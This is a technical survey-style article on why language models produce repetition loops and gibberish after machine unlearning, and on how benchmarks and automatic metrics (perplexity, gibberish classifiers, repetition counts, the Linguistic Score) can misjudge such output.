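# Degenerate and incoherent text from language models after unlearning

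## What unlearning is and what broken output looks like

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces a chosen part of what it learned. For large language models, this usually involves a short extra round of training, which often damages more than the targeted knowledge. A model that has just lost a set of facts may answer a question about them by repeating one word or printing unrelated symbols, and in bad cases it does the same for questions on other topics.

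People want to remove material from models for several reasons. Some are legal. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to demand the erasure of their personal data, and that the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, were concerned about weapons. Developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, where a clever prompt can still reach it. If the knowledge is removed, the model can't reveal it even when a prompt gets past the refusal. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, also wanted to remove harmful replies, factual errors and text that breaks a platform's changing policies.

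The clean way to remove material from a model is to delete it from the training data and train again from the beginning. The retrained model cannot reproduce material it was never trained on, but retraining for each request is far too expensive. A request may concern one private person with a single Wikipedia article, while the original training run used millions of dollars' worth of data and computing. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for the work of unlearning to grow only in proportion to the amount of material to forget. Nearly all current methods start from the finished model and try to approximate the retrained one without building it.

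Two collections of examples define the job. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. A forget prompt asks for the removed material; an unrelated prompt has nothing to do with it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the usual compromise as one quantity to minimize,

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r),$$

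where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell_f$ is a penalty for still knowing the forget set $D_f$, $\ell_r$ is a penalty for getting worse on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts.

Some researchers do not aim to match a retrained model. Yao and colleagues wanted only to move the output on a forget prompt as far as possible from the unwanted one. Because they had examples of bad answers but none of good ones, they counted whitespace and nonsense strings as acceptable results. A retrained model would lack some facts but write as fluently as any comparable model, so if the goal is to match it, nonsense is a sign that the unlearning went wrong.

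The methods fall into a handful of families:

- gradient ascent (GA) and its close relatives gradient difference and KL minimization;
- bounded versions of gradient ascent, chiefly negative preference optimization (NPO);
- methods that act on the model's internal activations, chiefly representation misdirection (RMU), or on the spread of its predictions;
- training toward a replacement answer, such as "I don't know";
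- selective methods, which act on only some of the words in the forget set.

Ren and colleagues also list methods that leave the model's parameters alone and alter the prompt or filter the output.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

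$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "Carmen Montenegro writes historical", and only four tokens can come next: "fiction" with a logit of 4, "novels" with 2, "romance" with 1 and "running" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 83%, 11%, 4% and 1.5%. These depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding ten to all four has no effect, but lowering one raises the probabilities of the other tokens. If the logit of "fiction" falls from 4 to 0, its probability drops to 8%, "novels" rises to 61%, and "running", which makes no sense here, rises from 1.5% to 8%.

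The decoding method is the rule for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities and would print "fiction" in about 83 runs out of 100. The choice of method matters for damaged models because small risks add up under sampling. If the chance of an unsuitable token is 1.5% at every step, more than half of all 50-token answers will contain at least one. Greedy decoding would never print one as long as a suitable token is the most probable at every step.

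Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures in bits how widely the model spreads its probability at one step. The four-token example has an entropy of about 0.86 bits. It would be 0 if one token held all the probability and 2 if the four were equally likely. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 15 bits.

Perplexity applies to a whole text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a scoring model gives to each token, which Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, write as

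$$2^{-\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i} \log_2 P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, X)},$$

with $X$ for the prompt, $y_i$ for the token at position $i$, $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before it and $|Y|$ for the number of tokens. Take a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The whole answer has their product, 1/64, and a perplexity of 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means predictable text.

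A perplexity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text was scored and which model scored it. Tian and colleagues had the unlearned model score the correct answer to each question. On the private facts it was supposed to lose, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a perplexity of 1.02 before unlearning, which is near-perfect recall, and more than ten billion after gradient ascent. This measures how improbable the right answer had become, but not what the model wrote instead. Yao and colleagues had the original model score the unlearned model's output, which is much closer to a measure of writing quality.

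### The benchmarks

For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented writers, such as Carmen Montenegro. No web page mentions these people, so an experimenter knows where a model got its facts about them. The researcher trains a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the writers, which gives a forget set of 40, 200 or 400 questions. A second copy of the starting model, trained only on the remaining writers, serves as the retrained model and takes little compute to train. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto test bed for language models, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, from October 2026, still reports results on it.

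Model utility, one of TOFU's two headline scores, measures how well a model keeps the knowledge it should retain after unlearning. The benchmark tests this with questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) counts 100 questions about real authors and 117 about world facts. For each of the three sets, the benchmark measures the probability the model gives the right answer, the overlap in wording between its answer and the reference, and how strongly it prefers true answers to false ones. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single very low score lowers it sharply. With eight scores at 0.9 and one at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

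Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forget set, using the truth ratio. For the question about Montenegro's genre, the benchmark takes a reworded true answer (historical fiction) and five false ones built on the same template (such as romance). It divides the average probability of the false answers by the probability of the true one, after adjusting for length. The true answer is reworded because training inflates the probability of the exact phrasing used in training. A model that retains the information about Montenegro has a ratio well below 1, and a model without it should have a ratio closer to 1.

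A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two models' ratios, one per forget question, by finding the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The p-value of that test is the forget quality. A high value means the test finds no significant difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When Maini and colleagues compared a Llama-2-7B model that had learned all 200 authors and unlearned none with the retrained model for the 20-author task, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹. The starting model scored only 0.003 on the same comparison, even though it had never seen a TOFU author, because the retrained model had picked up the style and habits of the other 180 biographies.

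Maini and colleagues also warned that a model producing gibberish can score well on forget quality, because it may give the true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities and so match the retrained model's ratios. But this does not always happen. In their own checks, a model with random parameters got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹, as bad as the model that had forgotten nothing. They relied on model utility to detect broken models, which works when the damage spreads beyond the forget set. Both scores can miss damage confined to the forget set, because forget quality uses only the probabilities of answers prepared in advance and model utility leaves the forget set out. Neither involves reading the model's replies to forget prompts.

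Two other common benchmarks are KnowUnDo and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The privacy part of KnowUnDo, by Tian and colleagues, covers 60 invented authors. A model should forget their addresses, e-mail addresses and parents but keep their names, genres, birth details and awards. *ReLearn* (2025) uses this part alongside TOFU. The published version of WMDP, in *The WMDP Benchmark*, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that stand in for hazardous knowledge.

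### Four answers to one question

One of the forget prompts in KnowUnDo is "How can fans reach out to Priya Gupta?" Gupta is a fictional person, and her home address is among the facts the model should unlearn. An unlearned model could reply in four ways.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| The remembered fact | sending mail to her residence at 780 Lotus Court |
| A fluent wrong answer | sending mail to her publisher at 12 Harbour Road |
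| A refusal | I don't have that information. |
| Degenerate text | her her her her her her her |

The top row is the reference answer in the dataset. The publisher's address is made up for illustration, and the refusal is one of about a hundred stock phrases that Maini and colleagues used to train models to decline. The bottom row is real output from Llama-2-7B-Chat after Tian and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the private facts and ordinary training to the facts worth keeping.

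Only the bottom row is degenerate text, meaning output that fails as language through repetition, random tokens or broken grammar. The wrong address may mislead a reader and the refusal may annoy one, but both are coherent English that a retrained model could plausibly have written. Which one a method should aim for is a separate question from whether the model can still write.

Degenerate text takes two main forms, repetition loops and high-entropy gibberish, and the replies about Gupta are mostly loops. A variant that kept the model close to its original predictions on the retained facts produced "Sign Sign Sign". Training on random labels produced a single character code, repeated. Even MemFlex, which Tian and colleagues proposed because it changes only selected parts of the model, answered "her her her" to this prompt, although it kept about 82% of the facts it was meant to keep.

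Some outputs are only partly broken. Unlearning with adversarial samples, which trains the model toward its own most likely wrong tokens, produced "by mail mail her her at 10,". This is ungrammatical, but a reader can still make out the rough form of the original answer. Other answers begin well and then break down. When Maini and colleagues asked an unlearned Llama-2-7B about the literary future of Raven Marais, another TOFU author, the reply began "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind" and then became "running running running".

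Multiple-choice tests don't show whether a model's writing has become incoherent. Fan and colleagues applied two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, separately to Llama-3 8B Instruct and gave both resulting models a WMDP question. Both picked a wrong option, which the benchmark counts as a success, but both produced nonsense when allowed to write freely.

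## Repetition loops and random gibberish

Degenerate text can come from a model that is too certain about the next token or from one that is not certain enough. In a repetition loop, the model puts nearly all its probability on a token it has just written. If that token has a probability of 99% and three others share the rest, the entropy of that step is about 0.1 bits. In high-entropy gibberish, the model spreads its probability over many tokens that do not fit. If 1,000 such tokens had equal probabilities, the entropy would be about 10 bits and the model would pick one at random.

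Entropy alone doesn't separate a broken model from a healthy one, because a healthy model's entropy can be low or high depending on the context. After "The capital of France is", a healthy model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris", while at the start of a story it spreads its probability over hundreds of sensible tokens. A damaged model puts probability on the wrong tokens.

### Real examples

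In an experiment on copyright, Yao and colleagues trained three models on the first Harry Potter novel and then applied gradient ascent to it, while a second training term kept the models' predictions on other books close to the original ones. They then prompted each model with about 200 characters of the novel and used greedy decoding. In all six published examples, OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, continued with "Harry Harry Harry" and nothing else, and only about one token in 140 was distinct. The larger OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 output blanks instead. OPT-1.3B still wrote ordinary prose when prompted with passages from other books.

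*ReLearn* includes a similar case from KnowUnDo. When asked for the email address of Isabella Marquez, an invented author, a Llama-2-7B-Chat model replied with the word "at" 128 times, the maximum answer length. The experimenters had combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set and changed only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. The answer had a perplexity of 1.30, close to the minimum of 1, because a long run of one word is very easy to predict.

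The best match for random text is an earlier experiment in which Yao and colleagues applied plain gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B for about 1,000 batches of harmful questions and answers. When asked about the odds of someone finding a body in a dumpster, the model replied "httpsbleacherbleacherin". Another reply broke down into stray words and single letters on separate lines. Yao and colleagues did not measure entropy, so calling this high-entropy gibberish is a judgement from how the text looks. In the same experiment, the model also got stuck in a loop, repeating "### Answer:" when asked which language all people in Europe speak.

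Many broken answers start well and then decay, like the TOFU answer about Raven Marais that ended in "running running running". After gradient ascent, Llama 2 answered a question about recording people outside their homes with "100% yes." and then repeated "texttt", probably a leftover from a typesetting command, many times without spaces. When asked a harmless question about vaccines, it listed three real ones before the "texttt" began.

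Answers can decay like this because each token the model generates becomes part of the context for its next prediction, and a context containing a nonsense token is less like the text the model trained on. If the chance of an unsuitable token were 1.5% after clean text but 50% after another unsuitable token, most answers would begin cleanly and the errors would come in clusters.

Models that have not undergone unlearning can degenerate in the same way. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When listing the 88 constellations, the smallest model tested, E2B, got most of the first 47 right, then wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88 while continuing to number them correctly. It looped in seven of eight runs on this prompt. They call this a soft loop, as opposed to a tight loop,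 in which the model repeats one short phrase word for word.

### Why a loop keeps going

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues described how a language model becomes more likely to generate tokens it has already generated. Models learn to continue patterns, so each time a phrase repeats, another repeat becomes more likely. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) observed this in Llama models in *FOCUS & RePAIR*. The average probability of the repeated tokens rose as the repetition went on, then levelled off at a high value.

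Once a loop starts, it rarely ends by itself. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from sixteen ordinary models. More than 96% of the repetitive passages continued until the model reached its 4,096-token limit.

The model may repeat "at" because of the answer it was meant to forget, which said that Marquez "can be contacted via email at", followed by the address. A model that has lost the address but kept the rest of the sentence would reach "at" with nothing suitable to put after it. *ReLearn* offers some support for this explanation by examining which words each successive layer of a model favours when predicting the next word. For a prompt about Carlos Rivera's mailing address, the intact model's layers moved from general words such as "address" and "location" to a fragment of the real answer. In a model unlearned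 with NPO, "address" still appeared before the 20th layer, but "at" replaced it in the later layers.

Lee and colleagues split the problem into loop entry, the chance that a text falls into a repetitive stretch, and loop persistence, the chance that it stays there for one more step. They worked on pruned models, which have had some parts removed so that they are smaller and need less computation. They located the point where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. Changing these two tokens out of 200 was often enough to avoid the loop. When an unpruned Llama model sampled its tokens, the change cut the share of repetitive texts from 5.9% to 0.7%. With greedy decoding, the share fell from 26.6% to 10.8%.

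They then put an upper limit on the chance that a text becomes repetitive:

$$P(\text{repetitive}) \le R \cdot \bar\rho^{\,\ell}$$

Here $R$ is the chance of entering a loop, $\bar\rho$ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more step, and $\ell$ is the number of consecutive steps the loop needs to dominate the text. Halving $R$ halves the limit, but a small cut in $\bar\rho$ can shrink the limit much more because the formula raises $\bar\rho$ to the power $\ell$.

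The chance of staying depends on what else the decoding method allows. Under top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total reaches a set share such as 90%. It then draws from those. If the tokens that continue the loop hold probability $a$ and the kept tokens that would leave it hold $e$, the chance of staying is

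$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}.$$

Lee and colleagues call $e$ the escape mass. Suppose "at" has a probability of 80% and one sensible alternative has 15%. The chance of staying in the loop is 84% per step, and about 3% of loops would last another 20 steps. If "at" has 89% and the alternative 2%, the chance of staying is 98%, and 64% would last that long. Once "at" passes 90%, the sampler drops all other tokens, and the model cannot leave the loop while "at" stays above that level.

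According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, pruning made loops easier to enter because the smaller model gave some probability to tokens that had almost none in the full model. It also made loops harder to leave because the smaller model lost alternatives that were almost equally likely in the full model. Unlearning could plausibly do the same, since it also lowers some probabilities and raises others without much control over where the probability goes. But Lee and colleagues tested only pruned and unpruned models, so applying their result to unlearning is an inference. A direct test would repeat the two-token swap on a model after gradient ascent. If unlearning mainly makes loops easier to enter, the text should recover. If every alternative at that point is also unsuitable, the swap should produce a different kind of broken text.

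### What decoding settings change

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a model can stay in a loop even when a good alternative has a probability of 49%. Lee and colleagues found that their unpruned model wrote repetitive text 26.6% of the time under greedy decoding and 5.9% under top-p sampling. After pruning and a short repair by fine-tuning, the rates were about 63% under greedy decoding and 12 to 15% under top-p sampling. An unlearned model that looks broken under greedy decoding may therefore look much better under sampling.

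Strong loops persist even with sampling. The model that wrote "at" 128 times was sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and so were the looping Gemma 4 models. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, and values below 1 shift probability towards the tokens that were already most likely.

Sampling exposes gibberish better than greedy decoding, because it outputs some of the unsuitable tokens that greedy decoding passes over. Limiting the sampler can hide these tokens again. In the *ReLearn* experiments, the sampler chose only from the five most probable tokens at each step, which excludes the many improbable ones.

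Limiting which tokens the sampler can choose can even make a spread-out distribution look like a loop. When *ReLearn* applied gradient ascent to Gemma-2-2B, the model's probabilities became flatter and spread over unrelated tokens, as expected for gibberish. However, its answer alternated between an old spelling of "myself" and "avoient", an archaic French verb form. A likely explanation is that the same few tokens stayed on top by small margins, and the sampler could pick nothing else. The text looks repetitive, but the model was not as confident as one that writes "at" 128 times must be. Telling the two cases apart requires the probabilities as well as the text.

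A repetition penalty lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a new token extended a stretch of at least four tokens that had occurred before. In three ordinary models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this happened at 12.4% of steps without a penalty and 8.3% with one. The paper's method, which penalizes a token only if it would continue an earlier passage, reduced the rate to 6.5%. Both methods act during generation and leave the model's parameters unchanged.

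A repetition penalty could turn an unlearned model's loop into random gibberish. Suppose the only candidates for each next token are "at" with a logit of 8, "her" with 5, "12" with 4.5 and "https" with 4. Softmax gives "at" a probability of 91%. A penalty that divides its logit by 1.3 lowers this to 62%, and the chance of sampling "at" twenty times in a row falls from about 15% to less than one in 10,000. The model now prints a random mix of the four tokens. A test that counts repeated words would record an improvement, although the reader still has no usable answer.

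Strong penalties can also damage text that was fine. Lazaridis and colleagues set the penalty to 1.30 on another Gemma 4 model, E4B, and 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the maximum length with worsening syntax. The penalty had lowered the probability of command names that the program needed to reuse. It also changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". An evaluator who applies such a penalty to an unlearned model could blame unlearning for errors the penalty caused.

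Lazaridis and colleagues tried to repair the models by editing a few internal units. In E2B, reversing the effect of one neuron removed the loops on the prompts they had used to find it. Across all four models, on new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced the number of looping texts from 46 to 12 out of 384 but did not supply any missing facts.

### Does the form reveal the method?

It would be convenient if loops were the sign of one unlearning method and gibberish the sign of another. The evidence for this is weak. When asked how fans could reach Priya Gupta, Llama-2 models unlearned with gradient ascent and with NPO both answered "at at at". The average perplexities that *ReLearn* reports for answers to forget prompts also vary too much within each method:

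| Method | Llama-2, KnowUnDo | Llama-2, TOFU | Gemma-2, KnowUnDo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 8.6 | 17 | 10 |
| GA, with training on the retain set | 1.3 | 2.8 | over 10⁶ |
| GA, kept close to original predictions on the retain set | 54 | 2.8 | 12 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 1.7 | at least 10⁷ | over 10¹² |
| NPO, kept close to original predictions on the retain set | 23 | at least 10⁹ | over 10¹³ |

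GPT-4o rated the fluency of most of the unlearned models' answers between 1 and 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. The main exception was NPO in the last row, which scored 4.65 and 3.76 on Llama-2. A perplexity near 1 suggests loops, and a very high one suggests that the scoring model assigned extremely low probability to at least some of the text. Gradient ascent with retain training had a perplexity near 1 on Llama-2 and a very high one on Gemma-2. NPO with retain training had a perplexity near 1 on one benchmark and a very high one on another.

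These averages are rough evidence. A few extreme answers can produce a huge mean, and on TOFU's retain questions the NPO model in the fourth row had an average perplexity above 10⁸ even though GPT-4o rated its fluency at 3.8. The learning rate for that method was also 30 times higher on TOFU than on KnowUnDo, so the table can't show whether the model, the data or the learning rate changed the form of the degenerate text. It does show that the form can't be predicted from the method's name alone. *ReLearn* left out methods that act on a model's internal activations, so it doesn't show whether those have a typical form.

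Loops also occur without unlearning. Kwon and Zou gave their sixteen models very short prompts, such as "Actually,", without the usual chat formatting. Repetitive passages appeared in 1.9% of the texts from DeepSeek models and 10.3% of those from Qwen models. OPT-2.7B, one of the models Yao and colleagues used, answered a prompt with a string of "###" before they had unlearned anything. An experimenter therefore needs to measure how often the original model loops, under the same prompts and decoding settings, before attributing a loop to unlearning. Linking a form of degenerate text to an unlearning method would also require applying several methods to one model at comparable strength and recording the entropy at every step.

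## Automatic measures: classifiers, perplexity and repetition counts

An unlearning experiment can produce hundreds of models, each with hundreds of answers to forget prompts. That is too much text for anyone to read, so researchers score it automatically, usually with perplexity, counts of repeated words, a classifier trained to recognise gibberish, or a formula that combines these. Each of these measures gives normal or even excellent scores to some kinds of degenerate text.

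### The gibberish classifier

Jindal (2021) published the classifier that unlearning researchers have adopted, *Gibberish Detector*, as a filter for the messages people type into English-language chatbots. It is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model that reads text but does not write it, and it sorts a text into one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Jindal's example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Even the single words mean nothing | dfdfer fgerfow2e0d qsqskdsd |
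| Word salad | Real words that mean nothing together | 22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai |
| Mild gibberish | Errors of grammar or word choice that spoil the meaning | Madhur study in a teacher |
| Clean | A complete and meaningful sentence | I love this website |

The classifier takes the text as input, without the question it answers. It computes one logit for each of the four classes, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. P(clean) is the probability of the last class.

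Suppose an answer gets 40% for clean, 55% for mild gibberish and 5% for noise and word salad combined. Its P(clean) is 0.40, which looks like a failure. But Jindal also suggests merging classes to suit the application, for example by counting only noise and word salad as gibberish. The same answer then passes with 95%. Two experimenters can therefore run the same classifier on the same text and disagree about whether the text is gibberish.

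Jindal reports that the classifier is 97.36% accurate on validation data, or about one mistake in 38 texts. That figure applies to texts like those in the training set. The documentation names the training set but doesn't describe its size or origin, and all the examples it shows are short phrases. Answers from an unlearned model can run to 128 tokens or more and may begin well and then deteriorate. The classifier's accuracy on such answers is an open question.

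The class definitions suggest how it should treat some typical answers:

- A refusal such as "I don't have that information" is a complete sentence, so it should count as clean.
- A one-word answer such as "Copenhagen" is harder to place. It is a perfectly good answer, but it is not a complete sentence.
- A loop such as "at at at" fits the definition of word salad, because "at" is a real word and the whole means nothing. None of the published examples contains a repeated word, though, so the classifier may never have learned to recognise this pattern.

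Some loops may not reach the classifier. In *ReLearn*, a Llama-2 model unlearned with NPO answered a question about Elvin Mammadov, a TOFU author, with only line breaks. DistilBERT's tokenizer discards line breaks, so the classifier would receive an empty string. DistilBERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, and Jindal's sample code cuts off the rest, so a long answer that breaks down after that point would look clean.

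*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) made the classifier a standard tool. It is a software framework that combines nine unlearning methods and three benchmarks under one set of measures. Its forget fluency score is the classifier's result on answers about the forgotten material, which TOFU's model utility leaves out. The framework's overall utility score is the harmonic mean of model utility and forget fluency, each divided by its value before unlearning.

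They used it to compare eight methods for making a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model forget 20 TOFU authors. SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, had a utility of 1.00 and NPO 0.99. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, had 0.79, and RMU had 0.61. The comparison table gives only this combined figure, which is the harmonic mean of two parts that can't exceed 1. Because the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.65 is 0.79, the forget fluency of gradient difference must have been at least 65% of the original model's, a mild loss for a method known for producing loops. Either the text was better than in other experiments or the classifier was lenient, and the combined score isn't enough to tell which.

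In the same paper, Dorna and colleagues also tested 12 measures of forgetting on 60 models, half of which had been trained on the forget set. They did not run a comparable test of forget fluency. A suitable test would be to collect loops, random tokens, refusals and good answers from unlearned models, have people label them, and compare the labels with P(clean).

A gibberish score measures only whether text is readable, so it has to be reported with a measure of retained knowledge. In *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) removed what LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, knew about 10% of the people in a benchmark. On the forget set, gradient ascent scored 83.7%, NPO 89.9% and training toward "I don't know" 94.4%, where a higher score means more readable text. The model trained toward "I don't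 know" also scored 91.7% on people it was supposed to remember, but the overlap between its answers and the correct ones had fallen to 5.7%, from 49.7% before unlearning. Presumably it was declining questions it should have answered.

### Perplexity

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists perplexity among the most frequently used measures of how well an unlearned model still works. Researchers read a low value as a sign of fluency, confidence or meaningful text. These are different properties, and the one perplexity reflects depends on the model doing the scoring and the text it scores.

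In *Decouple to Forget* (2026), the unlearned model scores its own answer, so the result measures how confident the model is in what it wrote. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) instead uses a separate scorer, a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, which measures how predictable the output is to a different model. Yao and colleagues also use a separate scorer, the original model before unlearning.

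*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses the unlearned model to score human-written Wikipedia passages in its Harry Potter experiment, instead of scoring text that the unlearned model generates. The test therefore can't show what the model writes in response to a forget prompt. A model like Yao and colleagues' OPT-1.3B, which looped only on passages from the novel, could easily pass.

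Degenerate text can have a low perplexity. The answer in *ReLearn* that consisted of "at" 128 times had a perplexity of 1.30, which means its tokens had a geometric mean probability of $1/1.30$, or about 77%. The intact model's answers to the forget prompts had an average perplexity of 8.60, or about 12% per token. A ranking that treats lower perplexity as better would therefore put the repeated "at" far ahead of the correct answers.

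Loops also improve the score of an answer that begins well. If 64 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 8.6 are followed by 64 tokens of a loop with a perplexity of 1.01, the whole answer has a perplexity of about 2.9, which keeps falling as the loop continues. A mixture of looping and gibberish is even more misleading for an evaluator. If half the answer is a loop at 1.01 and the other half is gibberish at 73, the overall perplexity is 8.6, the same as the intact model's.

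Computing perplexity with a separate model, such as GPT-2, helps detect random tokens to which the unlearned model gave high probability, because the separate model doesn't share the damage. Loops would still get low perplexity, because after a dozen repetitions of "at", GPT-2 will also give a high probability to another one.

Perplexity can also penalize good text. Asked how fans could reach Priya Gupta, a model trained with the method proposed in *ReLearn* answered that they could use the communication channels normally associated with such people. The answer is stiff but grammatical, and it reveals no private information. Its perplexity was 46.74, compared with 7.43 for the intact model's answer, which included the private addresses. The intact model had been trained on the facts about Gupta, which probably made its answer easier to predict. A fluent substitute lacks this advantage, so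 effective unlearning can raise perplexity.

### Who scored the text in *ReLearn*?

*ReLearn* reports perplexities for NPO on TOFU that reach ten million and above. Such values are too high for the unlearned model to have produced by scoring its own answers in the ordinary way.

Greedy decoding is the easiest case because it always takes the most probable token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens whose probabilities add up to 1, so the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/32,000. If the same model then scores the text after the same prompt, the perplexity can't exceed 32,000.

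The *ReLearn* experiments used sampling, which raises the limit because it can pick less probable tokens. The settings were a temperature of 0.7, a restriction to the five most probable tokens, and a top-p cutoff of 90%. The steps below assume that the sampler applied them in that order, which is the usual one.

1. The sampler can draw the second-ranked token only if the first holds less than 90% of the five tokens' total. The other four then share more than 10%, and the second-ranked token, as the largest of the four, has at least 2.5%.
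2. It therefore has at least 2.5/90 of the first token's probability after the temperature adjustment. Undoing the temperature means raising this ratio to the power 0.7, which gives about 8%.
3. The tokens in third, fourth and fifth place have to clear a higher bar, so no sampled token can have less than about 8% of the top token's probability.
4. The top token has at least 1/32,000, so the perplexity of an answer can't exceed about 400,000.

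The reported averages are at least 25 times higher than that limit. The appendix describes perplexity as the model's confidence in the text it generates but does not name the scoring model. Perhaps a different model did the scoring, or the same model scored the answers without the question or with different formatting. The limit would not apply in any of these cases. Readers can't compare these columns with perplexities from other papers without knowing how the answers were scored.

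The averages also don't show how common the problem was. The TOFU test used 200 forget questions. If 199 answers had a perplexity of 2 and one had a perplexity of two billion, the mean would be about ten million. One of the models with an average of ten million or more gave the line-break answer about Mammadov, which had a perplexity of only 1.90. Taking the median, or averaging the logarithms before converting back, would keep one extreme value from determining the result.

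### Counting repeated words

Counting repetition needs no scoring model. One common measure is the most frequent 4-gram's share of all 4-grams (runs of four consecutive words) in an answer. The answer with 128 repetitions of "at" contains 125 4-grams, all identical, so the share is 100%. An answer with 50 words of varied prose followed by "running" 50 times scores about 48%. Ordinary prose of that length scores a few percent.

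The share of the most frequent 4-gram drops quickly as the repeated unit gets longer. Two alternating words give 50%, and a repeated ten-word sentence gives only about 10%. The measure can miss a soft loop entirely. When Gemma 4 E2B got stuck on "Volans" in a numbered list of constellations, every run of four words contained a new number, so no 4-gram occurred twice and the highest share was below 1%.

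Short answers cause false alarms. "I don't have that information" has five words and therefore two 4-grams, each with a share of 50%, so a 20% threshold would flag every such refusal as a loop. A three-word answer has no 4-grams. The count also depends on how the text is split. A program that splits at spaces treats the "texttt" that Llama 2 printed many times without spaces as one long word. Counting the model's own tokens avoids this problem.

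Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use token entropy. The name is misleading next to the entropy of a model's predictions, because token entropy ignores the model's probabilities and looks only at how often each token occurs in the finished text:

$$TE = -\frac{\sum_i f_i \log f_i}{\log N}$$

Here $f_i$ is token $i$'s share of the text, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by $\log N$ puts the result between 0 and 1. The "at" loop scores 0 because one token makes up the whole text. The intact model's 41-word answer about Priya Gupta, which repeats a few words such as "to" and "her", scores about 0.91 if counted in words.

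The constellation list scores about 0.83 on token entropy, assuming each entry is a number and a one-word name. That is only a little lower than normal prose, even though nearly half of the list is wrong. Token entropy therefore picks up soft loops weakly, while the 4-gram share misses them.

Token entropy and 4-gram share cannot detect gibberish. A text of 100 different random tokens gets the best possible scores, a token entropy of exactly 1 and a 4-gram share of 1%. Coherent prose scores slightly worse because it repeats words like "the". An evaluator who picks the model with the highest token entropy may therefore pick one that writes random tokens.

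### The Linguistic Score

*ReLearn* tries to catch both forms with one formula, the Linguistic Score. The idea came from research on the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease, whose vocabulary shrinks. The score combines perplexity (PPL) with two older statistics of vocabulary. Brunet's index, BI, is low when a text uses many different words, and Honoré's statistic, HS, is high when many words occur only once:

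$$BI = N^{V^{-0.165}}, \qquad HS = \frac{100 \log N}{1 - V_1/V}$$

$N$ is the number of words in the text, $V$ the number of different words and $V_1$ the number that occur exactly once. An answer with 40 words, 30 of them different, has a Brunet's index of about 8. When an answer repeats a single word, $V$ is 1 and the index equals $N$, so the 128-word "at" loop scores 128.

To put the three on one scale, the formula takes logarithms and passes them through the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The final score is the harmonic mean:

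$$LS = HM\big(\sigma(-\log PPL),\ \sigma(-\log BI),\ \sigma(\log HS)\big)$$

With natural logarithms, the sigmoids and the logarithms cancel out and leave something much simpler:

$$LS = \frac{3}{3 + PPL + BI + 1/HS}$$

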